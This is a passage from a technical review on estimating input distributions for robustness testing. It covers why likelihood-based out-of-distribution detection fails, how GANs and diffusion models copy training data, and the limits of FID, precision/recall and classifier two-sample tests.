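But the error can be tiny by every measure that training uses. If a good CIFAR-10 model is altered to produce an image from the SVHN model once in 10^100 draws, the total variation distance between the old and new models is at most 10^(−100), and no feasible amount of CIFAR-10 data could reveal the change. Yet the altered model gives an SVHN image at least 10^(−100) times the density that the SVHN model gives it, which adds at most 332 bits, or 0.11 bits per dimension, to the image's score. SVHN images would therefore score about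 2.17 bits per dimension or lower, where lower means higher density, compared with 3.46 for CIFAR-10 test images. The two scores would be equal only if the altered model produced SVHN images as rarely as once in 10^1301 draws.

Guth and colleagues give a general version of this argument. If a class of images has frequency f and fills a volume V evenly, its density is f/V. The volume grows like r^d, where r is the typical width of the class and d is the number of dimensions, so the negative log density is d ln r − ln f. When d is large, the first term dominates, and the likelihood mostly reflects the class's volume rather than its frequency.

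A more accurate density model is not necessarily better at detecting unfamiliar images, which suggests that inaccuracy is not the main practical problem. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained flows of several sizes on CelebA, a dataset of faces, and found no strong association between the quality of the density model and its ability to detect CIFAR-10 images. In another experiment, they fitted normal distributions to features of ImageNet photographs and found that detection steadily improved as they deliberately made the fit worse.

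In one of their examples, a badly wrong model detects unfamiliar inputs better than the exact density does. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar inputs follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. Scoring inputs by the exact density of the familiar ones gives an AUROC of 0.855, because −2 and 2 get the same score. A model with its mean far below 0 scores larger inputs as more unusual and reaches 0.921, the best possible value.

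### Simple images and entropy

House numbers are smoother and plainer than photographs of animals. Kim and colleagues credit Serrà and colleagues with measuring this by the size of an image's compressed file, and with showing that simpler images receive higher likelihoods. Entropy, the average negative log density of a distribution under itself, makes the idea precise. Write P for the familiar distribution, Q for the unfamiliar one, P_θ for the model and H for entropy. The average log likelihood of familiar images is −H(P) − KL(P ‖ P_θ), and the same formula holds for Q. Subtracting one from the other gives a decomposition that Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, credit to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem:

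E_P[log P_θ] − E_Q[log P_θ] = KL(Q ‖ P_θ) − KL(P ‖ P_θ) + H(Q) − H(P).

A likelihood-based detector works only if the left side is positive. Training makes KL(P ‖ P_θ) small but has no access to Q. If Q has much lower entropy than P, the last two terms can outweigh the first, and the unfamiliar images receive the higher average likelihood. The pattern is one-way because the entropy terms favour correct detection when the model is trained on the low-entropy house numbers.

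Kim and Yoon tested the explanation by adding random noise to the SVHN images, which raises their entropy. As the noise increased, the AUROC of a CIFAR-10 Glow rose steadily from a very low value to nearly 1 at a noise standard deviation of about 0.01.

Kim and Yoon turned this into a correction for cases where nobody knows which images are unfamiliar. A separate network, already trained on a large image collection, compares each new image with stored training images. The method adds more noise to images with no close match, then computes the likelihood as before. This restored the expected order across ten pairs of datasets, but it worked about as well when they discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise. The comparison network therefore provides the information about what is familiar, and the density model does little more than measure the amount of noise.

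### Typical sets

A different explanation starts from the fact that the densest point of a high-dimensional distribution can look nothing like a sample from it. Suppose the distribution is a standard normal in 3,072 dimensions, centred on a plain grey image. The density at distance r from the centre is proportional to exp(−r²/2), so it is highest at the centre. But the volume of a thin shell at that distance is proportional to r^3071. The probability that a sample falls in the shell is proportional to the product of the two, which is greatest at r = √3071, about 55.4. Almost every sample lies between 53 and 58 from the centre.

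The centre of the distribution, a plain grey image, has the highest density, about 10^667 times that of a point at distance 55.4. Yet the probability of drawing a point within half that distance of the centre is below 10^(−424), so the distribution will almost never produce anything resembling the grey image.

The typical set consists of the points whose log density is close to the average. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed rejecting inputs outside this set, whether their likelihood is too low or too high. Their test averages the negative log likelihoods of a batch of inputs and compares the result with the average for the training data. They used validation images to set the largest difference the test accepts. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image SVHN batches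 and 100% of ten-image ones, with false alarms on 1% of CIFAR-10 batches.

Testing images in batches of ten is little help to a driver who needs a warning about the current frame. The test also fails when familiar and unfamiliar images have similar likelihoods. For Glow trained on CelebA, the likelihoods of faces and CIFAR-10 images overlapped so closely that no threshold on the average could separate them. Nalisnick and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limit on using likelihoods alone.

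Results from dual score matching weaken the theory further. Among 50,000 draws from a 4,096-dimensional normal distribution, the highest and lowest densities would differ by a factor well below 10^200. For the ImageNet photographs, the estimated factor was about 10^14,000. If that estimate is roughly right, the photographs do not have nearly the same log density, and a density band wide enough to include them will also include many unfamiliar images.

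### Changing the coordinates

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) argues that even a perfect density model cannot guarantee anomaly detection, whatever the number of dimensions. Density is probability per unit of volume, and volume depends on how we record the input.

Suppose a light sensor returns a brightness x between 0 and 1, with density 2x, so the brightest readings have the highest density. If the device stores x² instead, the density becomes 2x divided by the derivative 2x, which is 1 everywhere. If it stores x⁴, the density is 2x/4x³ = 1/(2x²), and the darkest readings have the highest density. Storing x⁴ instead of x therefore reverses the ranking by density, even though all three stored values contain the same information and the probability of every event is unchanged.

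Le Lan and Dinh show that the same is possible for images. Under weak assumptions, an invertible function can turn any distribution into the uniform distribution on a unit cube, where every input has density 1. The typicality test then also fails, because every input has the average log density. Other invertible functions can let an adversary rank inputs by density in almost any order. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) demonstrates such a failure on two overlapping normal distributions.

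Pixel values are the usual coordinates for photographs, but they are still a convention, and a detector that relies on them assumes that volume in pixel space is meaningful. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that this assumption is justified when unfamiliar inputs are uniformly distributed, by proving that likelihood is then the best possible score. Uniformly distributed pixels look like coloured static, so rejecting low likelihoods is the right way to detect static. Images of house numbers are far from uniformly distributed, so the proof does not justify using the same method to detect them.

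Li and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain that the odds that an input is unfamiliar are proportional to p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar). A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. The likelihood is only the denominator of this ratio, so it changes with the coordinates.

### When the failure appears in practice

Likelihood can fail, but how often it does has to be measured. Kim and colleagues tested a flow on 47 tabular datasets, where each input is a row of measurements instead of an image. The flow's average AUROC was 0.858, the best of the 14 methods compared. It did worse than guessing (an AUROC below 0.5) on only one dataset, called yeast, where it scored 0.465 and eight of the other 13 methods also scored below 0.5.

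Kim and colleagues count a case as a true reversal only if most competing methods beat the flow by a clear margin, and no tabular dataset met this definition. The definition is lenient towards the flow because it leaves out failures that other methods share, but the raw AUROC values support the same conclusion.

They attribute the difference partly to dimension, as most of the tables had fewer than 100 columns. To test this, they reduced images to a smaller number of roughly independent components. For a flow trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, the AUROC against SVHN rose from 0.08 with 1,024 components to 0.35 with 30. This is still worse than guessing, so low dimension alone does not prevent the reversal. Their other explanation is that neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, whereas columns in a table usually measure different things.

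Features from a pretrained network may offer a similar benefit for images. The same flow beat the other neural detectors on nine of ten sets of image and text features. But when Li and colleagues fitted normal distributions to such features, a better density model made detection worse. They also report that a Diffusion Transformer, a more recent type of image generator, can fail badly when its training loss is used as the score.

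### Setting a threshold

An engineer can still use likelihood in a monitor even if the density is wrong. Once the model and threshold are fixed, the engineer can estimate the false-alarm rate to within 1.4 percentage points from 10,000 fresh frames from the operational profile, just as for a failure rate. This works for any score, including a poor one, and in any coordinates.

The sample alone cannot give the rate of missed detections, because that rate depends on unfamiliar inputs that the sample does not contain. A threshold that rejects the least likely 1% of CIFAR-10 images would accept almost every image of a house number. To measure the miss rate, the engineer has to specify which unfamiliar inputs matter and collect examples of them. With enough examples, a classifier can estimate the density ratio directly, without a separate density model. Li and colleagues warn that this works only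 if the examples represent what the system will later encounter. They consider that unrealistic for autonomous driving, where each unfamiliar scene may differ from the last.

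## Models that generate new inputs

An engineer who has used up a test set and wants fresh images needs only a program that draws them from the right distribution, not the density of each image. Generative adversarial networks and diffusion models are the best-known programs of this kind, and neither outputs a density along with its images.

### Generative adversarial networks

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in 2014. It consists of two networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers z, perhaps a hundred of them, into an image. The discriminator takes an image x and returns D(x), its estimate of the probability that x is real. Write P for the distribution of real images and Q for that of generated ones. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to raise

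E_P[ln D(x)] + E_Q[ln(1 − D(x))]

and adjusting the generator to lower it. If P and Q have densities p and q, the best discriminator is D(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). When the generator matches the data exactly, this equals 1/2 everywhere and the sum takes its lowest possible value, −2 ln 2. In theory, then, training ends at the true distribution. But neither network outputs q(x). To compute it, we would have to find every z that the generator turns into x. If z has 100 numbers and the image has 3,072, the outputs also lie on a surface of at most 100 dimensions, so Q has no density on the cube at all.

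The theory assumes a discriminator of unlimited size. Arora, Ge and colleagues showed in 2017 that a limited one can fail to detect a generator that only repeats stored images. Suppose a generator has stored M real images and returns one of them at random. For a single fixed discriminator, Hoeffding's inequality keeps the average output over these M images close to the average over all real images. The number of images needed to ensure this for every discriminator with m parameters grows only with the logarithm of the number of such discriminators, which is roughly proportional to m. So once M is of order m/ε², up to a logarithmic factor, the two averages differ by at most ε for every discriminator of that size. The generator could still lack every kind of image much rarer than one in M.

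Early GANs often failed to generate even common kinds of image. Researchers call this failure missing modes or mode collapse, where a mode is a cluster in the distribution. Such a generator can still produce sharp, convincing images, so looking at them one by one does not reveal the problem.

*Do GANs Actually Learn the Distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) proposed a test that estimates how many distinct images a generator can produce. It uses the birthday paradox, in which a group of 23 people has about a one-half chance of including two who share a birthday. If a generator picks uniformly from M distinct images, a batch of s images contains no repeat with probability about exp(−s²/2M), which is one half when s is about 1.18√M. Arora and Zhang drew batches of images, had a program select the most similar pairs, and inspected them for duplicates. For one GAN trained on the CelebA face dataset,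 batches of about 400 contained a duplicate roughly half the time. This suggests that the GAN could produce on the order of 100,000 distinct faces, fewer than the roughly 200,000 photographs in the dataset.

The test detects a lack of variety among common outputs but not the absence of a rare one. Suppose a generator of road scenes picks from a billion distinct images, none of which shows a fallen cyclist. Only about one in 12,500 batches of 400 images would contain a duplicate, so the generator would almost always pass.

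### From noise to an image

Diffusion models avoid the contest between two networks. To train one, we take a clean image x, add normal noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, and adjust a network f to recover x from the noisy image y with the smallest possible squared error. Many clean images could have produced the same y, and the output with the smallest expected error is their average, E[x | y]. This average gives the score of the noisy images directly:

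∇ log p_σ(y) = (E[x | y] − y) / σ².

As in dual score matching, the score at a noisy image y is the average of (x − y)/σ² over the clean images x that could have produced y. So we can turn a denoiser into a score estimate by subtracting its input from its output and dividing by the noise variance σ².

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, generate an image by starting with pure noise of standard deviation 1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. They repeatedly apply the denoiser, move the image 1% of the way towards its output and add a little fresh noise. They estimate the remaining noise from the size of the denoiser's correction, and stop when that estimate falls to 0.05.

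They also show how denoising errors limit the error in the distribution. Let f* be the best possible denoiser, f the trained one, and MSE their mean squared errors at noise level σ. Then

KL(P ‖ P_f) ≤ ∫ [MSE(f, σ) − MSE(f*, σ)] σ^(−3) dσ,

where P_f is the distribution that the model generates and the integral runs over all noise levels from zero to infinity. The proof starts from a theorem by Song and colleagues, which bounds the KL divergence by the integral of σ times the expected squared error of the score. By the formula above, the error in the score is the difference between f and f* divided by σ², so squaring it gives a factor of σ^(−4). Finally, because f* is a conditional average, the squared error of any other denoiser equals that of f* plus the expected squared difference between their outputs. Substituting this excess error gives the bound.

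A perfect denoiser at every noise level would therefore give the exact distribution. Because of the factor σ^(−3), even small errors at low noise can add a lot to the bound. Suppose the trained denoiser fails to remove noise along one direction where the best denoiser would remove it. The excess error is then σ² and the integrand is 1/σ, so integrating adds 2.3 to the bound for every tenfold reduction in σ. Nobody knows the best denoiser f* for photographs, so nobody can compute the bound for them.

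### The exact minimiser copies its training set

Training doesn't have access to all clean images, only to n of them. The denoiser with the lowest training loss therefore averages over the training images x₁, …, xₙ alone:

f̂(y) = Σ wᵢ xᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²).

Suppose the squared distance from y to its nearest training image is 1 less than the squared distance to the second nearest. At σ = 1, the nearest image gets 1.6 times the weight of the second. At σ = 0.1, it gets about 5 × 10²¹ times the weight, so the output is practically a copy of that image. As the noise falls towards zero, every generated image ends at a training image, and the model is then a kernel density estimate whose bandwidth has shrunk to zero.

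*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) states that this copying is inevitable for the exact minimiser unless n grows exponentially with the dimension. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) contrasts diffusion models with classifiers, which can fit every training label and still do well on new images. A diffusion model that fits its training data perfectly can only return that data.

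Real diffusion models often generate new images, so something must keep them from reaching the minimum of the training loss. Marion and Wu sort the proposed explanations into three families. The network may be too small to store the training set, the training procedure may stop or settle before it reaches the minimum, or the architecture may favour smoother solutions. None of these guarantees that the new images appear with the right frequencies.

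### Two networks trained on different faces

Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested how much a diffusion model depends on its particular training images. They removed near-duplicates from CelebA, reduced the photographs to 80 by 80 pixels, and drew pairs of non-overlapping subsets containing from one to 100,000 images each. They trained a denoiser on each subset, using the same 7.6-million-parameter architecture, and then generated images with both denoisers in each pair from the same starting noise.

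With up to 100 training images, each network returned near-copies of its own training faces, so the two outputs showed different people. With 1,000, the outputs resembled training faces but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that did not resemble any image in either subset. Their denoising error was also the same on training and test images at every noise level. A second architecture gave similar results on 32-by-32-pixel pictures of bedrooms with only 20,000 training images.

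Agreement of this kind is stronger evidence than equal training and test errors, because two networks could have the same average error and still turn the same noise into different faces. However, for some starting noise, the two networks followed the same path at first and then diverged, producing different faces.

The networks also agree less about fine detail. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, replicated the experiment and then gave the networks 200 clean faces with noise added at a chosen level σ, instead of pure noise. They used cosine similarity to compare the directions in which the two networks moved each image. It is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for random ones. The similarity was high at σ = 1 but only 0.55 at σ = 0.001, even though each network had 100,000 training images. Denoising barely brought the images closer to the clean originals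 at σ = 0.05, and at lower noise it moved them further away.

The original sampling procedure stops at σ = 0.05, so the nearly identical faces could not have revealed this disagreement. The disagreement matters for robustness because, as Pavlova and Wei point out, typical adversarial perturbations are smaller than 0.05. A generator may show which faces are common but not how the density varies at the scale of an attack.

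### When copying starts

Training time affects copying as much as the amount of data does. Bonnaire and colleagues trained a network with four million parameters on sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale CelebA faces and generated 10,000 images at each of many points during training. They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

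Image quality, measured by FID, stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training images. The network began copying those images after about 300 steps per image, or about 600,000 steps with 2,048 images. For the roughly 500,000 steps in between, it generated good faces without copying. With fewer than about 330 images, there is no such interval. Larger networks reached both stages sooner, by the same factor.

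Copying starts later in larger datasets even when the network sees each image just as often as in smaller ones. Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole training set in every step, and the delay still grew in proportion to n. They attribute the delay to the shape of the exact minimiser, which has sharp features around individual training images. Networks learn smooth functions first and need much longer to fit these features.

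In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) found the same proportionality in much larger networks (about 500 million parameters) trained on subsets of CIFAR-10. After 262,144 steps, the share of generated images that were copies ranged from 1% for the largest subset (16,384 images) to 100% for smaller ones. When they stopped training on the largest subset at the onset of copying, none were copies and the FID was 5.4, its best value during training. They found the same pattern in models that generate text.

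Favero and colleagues also repeated the experiment with two disjoint sets of only 2,048 faces each. The two networks generated nearly identical faces until copying began, and then each network's output moved towards its own training set. Agreement therefore doesn't require 100,000 images if training stops before copying begins. But agreement is then weaker evidence of quality, because the networks agree from early in training, when they have learned little.

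Early stopping sets one stopping time for the whole dataset, but models start copying some images earlier than others. Merger and Goldt found that diffusion models mainly copy isolated training images, and they also compared whole categories. In CIFAR-10, pictures of aeroplanes and ships are more alike than pictures of cars and trucks, probably because many of the aeroplanes and ships have blue backgrounds. Their diffusion models copied the cars and trucks more often and, among the CelebA faces, copied people with hats more often than people without. Copying increased gradually with the distance between neighbouring images, whereas their theory for very high dimensions predicts an abrupt change.

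FID may not reveal that a model has started copying its training images. Marion and Wu trained a network with about 92 million parameters on 2,048 CIFAR-10 images and measured its FID against both training and test images. The two values stayed almost equal as the network went from generating new images to generating copies, because a set of copies has nearly the same overall statistics as a test set. Both values worsened for a while in the middle of training before improving, even though the training loss was low. Favero and colleagues saw FID worsen as copying increased, but they compared their generated images with all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, a much larger set than the one their network had copied.

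### Theories of the transition

Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, explain the change from copying training images to generating new ones by how much of the picture each pixel's prediction depends on. In their model, the prediction for a pixel depends only on a small patch of the noisy image around it. The model averages the training images' values at that pixel, weighting each image by the probability that it produced the patch. If one training image almost certainly produced the patch, the model copies that image's value. Otherwise it blends the values of many images, and different parts of the picture can draw on different training images.

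Picking out one of n equally likely images takes ln n nats of information, or 10.8 for the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Hunt and colleagues show that their model copies training images when a patch carries more than ln n nats about the clean image, and generates new images otherwise. A patch of fixed size carries more information as the noise falls, so patches must shrink to prevent copying. The number of training images needed to avoid copying is exponential in the information a patch carries, which can be far smaller than the number of pixels.

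This simplified model predicts the images real networks generate well early in training. Given the same starting noise, its images matched those of two common architectures with a median r² of about 0.85 to 0.93. The match was best after 10 to 30 passes through the data and then slowly declined. However, restricting the model to small patches prevents copying even if those patches leave out something that matters. If two headlights have to match across many pixels, the model must determine their appearance while the noise is high and the patches are large.

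Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, measure directly how much a model's output depends on its training set. Their "model information" is the information that one generated image carries about which of several trained models produced it. It is zero if all the models generate the same distribution. They trained models of four sizes on 10 to 100,000 ImageNet pictures, with four models for each combination of model size and training-set size, and fitted a formula to the results. Using only the three smaller model sizes, they predicted the results of training the largest on 250,000 pictures. The measured model information was within 7% of the prediction, the FID within 15%, and the models made no copies, as predicted.

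Image quality did not improve steadily with more data. Just past the point where copying stopped, the images were new but blurred, and FID was worse than with somewhat less data. Marion and Wu distinguish novelty, meaning that the images are not copies, from fidelity, meaning that they follow the true distribution. The word "generalization" often covers both, but pure noise, for example, is completely novel and has no fidelity. Marion and Wu think the question of why large models rarely copy is mostly solved, and that researchers should now study what the models learn.

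### Agreement between models and accuracy

To see what the disjoint-subset experiments measure, take any event A, such as "the image shows a fallen cyclist". Let P(A) be its true probability and q_S(A) the probability that a model trained on sample S gives it. Averaged over all the samples we might have drawn,

E[(q_S(A) − P(A))²] = Var[q_S(A)] + (E[q_S(A)] − P(A))².

The first term on the right is the model variance. The second is the square of the model bias, the distance between the average model and the truth. If we train two models on independent samples S and S′, then

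E[(q_S(A) − q_S′(A))²] = 2 Var[q_S(A)].

The true probability P(A) does not appear in this formula. Comparing two models measures only their variance, because any error they share cancels out.

The shared error can be large even in a simple case. Suppose half of all inputs cluster around −1 and half around 1, each cluster with a standard deviation of 0.1. Two engineers each fit a single normal distribution to their own 100,000 independent samples. Their estimated means will typically differ by less than 0.01, and their standard deviations by even less. But both fitted distributions put 38% of their probability between −0.5 and 0.5, where fewer than one real input in a million falls. With more data, the two fits would agree more closely, but this error would remain.

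Something similar can happen to neural networks. In *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026) analysed very wide networks whose weights barely change during training, with about as many training images as dimensions. They proved that these networks generate an approximately normal distribution whatever the data look like, and at best match the data's mean and covariance. This shows that a diffusion model can avoid copying and still learn the wrong distribution. The result doesn't describe the face generators above, since practical networks are more flexible, partly because their architectures take account of which pixels are neighbours.

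Favero and colleagues found a milder case when they trained a model on strings from an artificial grammar with several levels of rules. With a moderate number of training strings, the model learned only the lowest levels before it began to copy those strings. Stopping training early would prevent the copying, but the strings the model generated would still break the higher-level rules.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues measured model bias on artificial images for which they knew how well the best denoiser would do. For images with smooth regions and smooth boundaries, the network's error fell with the noise at close to the best possible rate. The network did worse on images of a single disk that varied only in position, size and two brightness levels. These images have five free parameters, so at low noise variance σ² the best denoiser leaves an error of about 5σ². The network also left noise in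 other directions, and the number of these directions grew as the noise fell. Errors at low noise have the most weight in the KL bound.

They then scrambled the pixels of 100,000 faces, using the same rearrangement for every face. The best possible denoiser could unscramble a face, clean it and scramble it again, so the lowest possible error was unchanged. But the trained network did much worse than on ordinary faces. Its success on photographs therefore depends on how well its architecture suits them, which cannot be measured by comparing two networks of the same architecture.

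For real photographs, the main evidence of low bias is that the generated images look good. Kadkhodaie and colleagues acknowledge that high visual quality doesn't guarantee low bias. The GANs with missing modes can produce convincing images too. Such images show that a generator produces plausible things, but not what it fails to produce or how often it produces each thing.

Even the variance may be too large for a precise robustness figure. Pai and colleagues prove that if the model information is I, the probability a model gives to an event differs from the average over all models by at most √(I/2) on average. Guaranteeing a difference of at most one percentage point therefore requires I to be at most 0.0002. They also calculate that I is about d²/4n when the data are normal and the model estimates only their covariance. For 3,072 dimensions and 100,000 images, I is about 24, so the bound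 guarantees nothing, and reducing I to 0.0002 would take about 12 billion images. The bound is pessimistic for an event chosen in advance, since it also covers events that depend on the training set, such as "the image is a copy of a training image". Still, the failure rates measured with two generators may differ by more than one percentage point even if their faces look the same.

Shared errors are hardest to notice in rare regions. If one face in a million has some unusual feature, a subset of 100,000 photographs lacks it with probability 90%, and two disjoint subsets both lack it with probability 82%. The two networks' treatment of such faces then comes from their common architecture and training procedure, so they may well make the same error. If both leave the feature out, or both make it ten times too rare, their generated faces will still look alike. Both subsets also come from one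 collection of celebrity portraits, so agreement between the networks gives no information about people whom a camera in use would see but who seldom appear in such portraits. An engineer who wants a generator to supply foggy junctions because the fleet has recorded only a few has the same problem, since the recorded data constrain the generator least in the scenes it has to supply.

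## Whether an estimated distribution can be checked

A density model or a generator can serve as a proxy for the unknown input distribution. Checking the proxy requires real inputs that were not used to train it, because two generators trained on disjoint data can agree and still share an error. Several methods compare such inputs with the proxy and can often prove that it is wrong, but none can prove that it is close to the true distribution without further assumptions.

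### Likelihood on held-out images

For a density model, the obvious check is the average negative log-likelihood of fresh images. Let P(x) be the true probability of an image with rounded pixel values and Q(x) the model's. Adding and subtracting log P(x) inside the average gives

E_P[−log Q(x)] = E_P[−log P(x)] + E_P[log(P(x)/Q(x))] = H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q).

The entropy H(P) is the same for every model, so the model with the lower score also has the lower KL divergence. Suppose one model scores 3.4 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 images and another scores 3.0. Over 3,072 dimensions, the first model's divergence is larger by about 1,229 bits. A divergence cannot be negative, so the first model's must be at least that large. The second model's divergence could be zero, or a better model could later show that it is also large.

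To turn a model's score into its divergence from P, we need the entropy H(P), and we can learn little about it from a sample. A source that picks images at random from a fixed list of a billion photographs has an entropy of log₂(10⁹), or about 30 bits, and 10,000 draws from it contain a repeat only about 5% of the time. If the list were drawn from a richer distribution with an entropy of 10,000 bits, a test set without repeats would look the same from either source. The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 scored 3.464 bits per dimension on test images, or about 10,640 bits per image. Its divergence would be about 10,610 bits if the images came from the list, and about 640 bits if they came from the richer distribution. The sample can't rule out the list, so we have to reject it using what we know about cameras.

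Generators that give no likelihood are even harder to check. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that, from N generated samples, no method that is valid for all distributions can guarantee that the KL divergence is above ln N, even if we know the true distribution exactly. For 10,000 samples, that limit is 9.2 nats, or 13 bits. This is because we could alter the generator so that, on average, one in N draws comes from the true distribution. The altered generator gives every image at least 1/N of its true probability, so the divergence is at most ln N. But more than a third of the time, N samples from it include no such draw and look just like samples from the original generator. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives the same limit when we know both distributions only through samples.

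A good likelihood is also weak evidence of how often a model produces each kind of image. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) gives the example of a good model mixed with noise, so that 99% of the samples are noise. The log-likelihood of a real image falls by at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats, which is about 0.002 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10. But the mixture's total variation distance from the true distribution is about 0.99, and a failure rate measured on its samples would mostly reflect how the network handles noise. Conversely, a lookup table of training images produces convincing samples but has a poor likelihood on test images.

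Theis and colleagues note that the noisy mixture can still work well for tasks such as filling in missing pixels, because the good component is far more probable once part of a real image is given. The noise affects a robustness average more, because the average uses the model's frequencies directly.

When a generator's likelihood wasn't available, researchers used to fit a kernel density estimate to its samples and score test images under that estimate. On MNIST, samples from the true distribution scored 243 nats by this method, while samples from a simple clustering model scored 313. Because the method can rank a crude model above the true distribution, it is no use for checking an estimated distribution.

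### Fréchet Inception Distance

FID takes its features from Inception-v3, a recognition network trained on ImageNet, which turns each image into 2,048 numbers. We then fit one multivariate normal distribution to the features of the real images and another to those of the generated images, and compute

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2)),

where μ is a mean, Σ is a covariance matrix and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. With a single feature, this is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. *MIND* (2026) explains that the formula gives the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the two normals (a version of Wasserstein distance that averages squared distances), and that its original purpose was to avoid the cost of computing a Wasserstein distance directly from samples.

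Two distributions with the same means and covariances get a distance of zero, even if one has several clusters and the other has only one. This matters because *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) reports that real features often form several clusters and are skewed. It also reports that recognition networks learn to ignore changes in texture and sharpness. Engineers who study adversarial perturbations care about detail at least that fine.

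The score also depends on the number of images. *MIND* points out that the estimated covariance matrix cannot have full rank with 2,048 images or fewer, so researchers usually generate 10,000 or 50,000. Even then FID is biased, and according to *HistoFID* (2026) the bias differs between generators, so the ranking of two generators can change for reasons unrelated to image quality. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) still treats this bias as a problem at practical sample sizes. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites evidence that FID underrates diffusion models of faces compared with human judgement, and that FID depends on how well the generated images match the classes of ImageNet.

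Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that a low FID does not mean two distributions are close. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, they trained generators to minimise FID directly. Measured against the ImageNet training set, 50,000 real validation photographs have an FID of 1.68, while their best generators reached 0.72. By this measure, the generated images are closer to the training photographs than the real validation photographs are.

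Yang and colleagues then repeated the comparison with the features of six networks and divided each distance by the one for the validation photographs. Their strongest generator, with an FID of 0.77, averaged 1.89 on this scale, where real photographs score 1. People who compared its images with real photographs also preferred the real ones more often. In another experiment, training on the features of a different network raised a generator's FID from 3.31 to 7.71 but lowered its six-network average from 13.70 to 5.85. The six-network average is harder to score well on than FID, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it still compares only means and covariances.

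### Precision and recall

A generative model can produce unrealistic images or fail to produce some kinds of real image. FID combines both errors in one score, while precision and recall measure them separately. In a common version, we draw a ball around each real image in feature space, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball drawn the same way around the generated images.

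Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) showed in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* that these measures do not reveal when two distributions are identical, and that outliers distort them, because an isolated image has distant neighbours and therefore a very large ball. In Yang and colleagues' results, the real validation photographs have a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.66, slightly below the strongest generator's 0.77 and 0.68.

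Naeem and colleagues proposed replacements called density and coverage, and others have proposed more. In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) tested six pairs of measures on artificial distributions for which they knew how a sound measure should behave. Every measure failed many of the tests. None reliably detected a large difference in one coordinate when many others were identical, probably because the measures use Euclidean distance, where the other coordinates obscure that difference. When a single wide cluster replaced two separate ones, none of the six measures of diversity behaved as it should. Density, which is close to 1 for identical distributions, rose to about 200 in some tests where the distributions differed.

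Räisä and colleagues argue that a measure that fails on such simple distributions is unlikely to work on complicated ones, such as those of photographs. They accept that an imperfect measure can still help choose between generators. But they conclude that none of the measures can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms, which an engineer needs to know before relying on a proxy.

Measures built from balls are also not very sensitive to frequency. If a generator produces foggy junctions ten times too rarely, a few of its images may still be close enough to the real ones to keep recall high. But a failure rate averaged over the generated images would give foggy junctions a tenth of their proper weight.

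### Training a classifier to find the difference

A classifier two-sample test lets a network look for differences itself. We train it to separate real images from generated ones and measure its accuracy on fresh images, half of them real. Let A be the set of images that it labels "real". Its accuracy is

½ P(A) + ½ (1 − Q(A)) = ½ + ½ (P(A) − Q(A)),

which is at most ½ plus half the total variation distance. A classifier with accuracy a therefore proves that the distance is at least 2a − 1, apart from the sampling margin. An accuracy of 50% proves nothing, since another classifier might do better.

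In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) tested whether a network could tell real images from those of seven generators trained on CIFAR-10. A four-layer network did so with 94.6% to 99.9% accuracy, depending on the generator, and reached 97.0% for DDPM, a diffusion model. With 20,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about one percentage point, so the total variation distance between DDPM's images and real ones was at least 0.92. A two-layer network reached only 59.1% on DDPM, which would have suggested a much closer match.

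But a large total variation distance may not matter for robustness. *Training Discriminative Models to Evaluate Generative Ones* (2018) warns that visual artefacts may make it too easy to separate generated images from real ones. Suppose a generator is perfect except that it rounds every pixel value down to an even number. A classifier could tell its images from real ones almost without error, although rounding changes each pixel value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. The network under test might well treat the rounded and unrounded images the same way.

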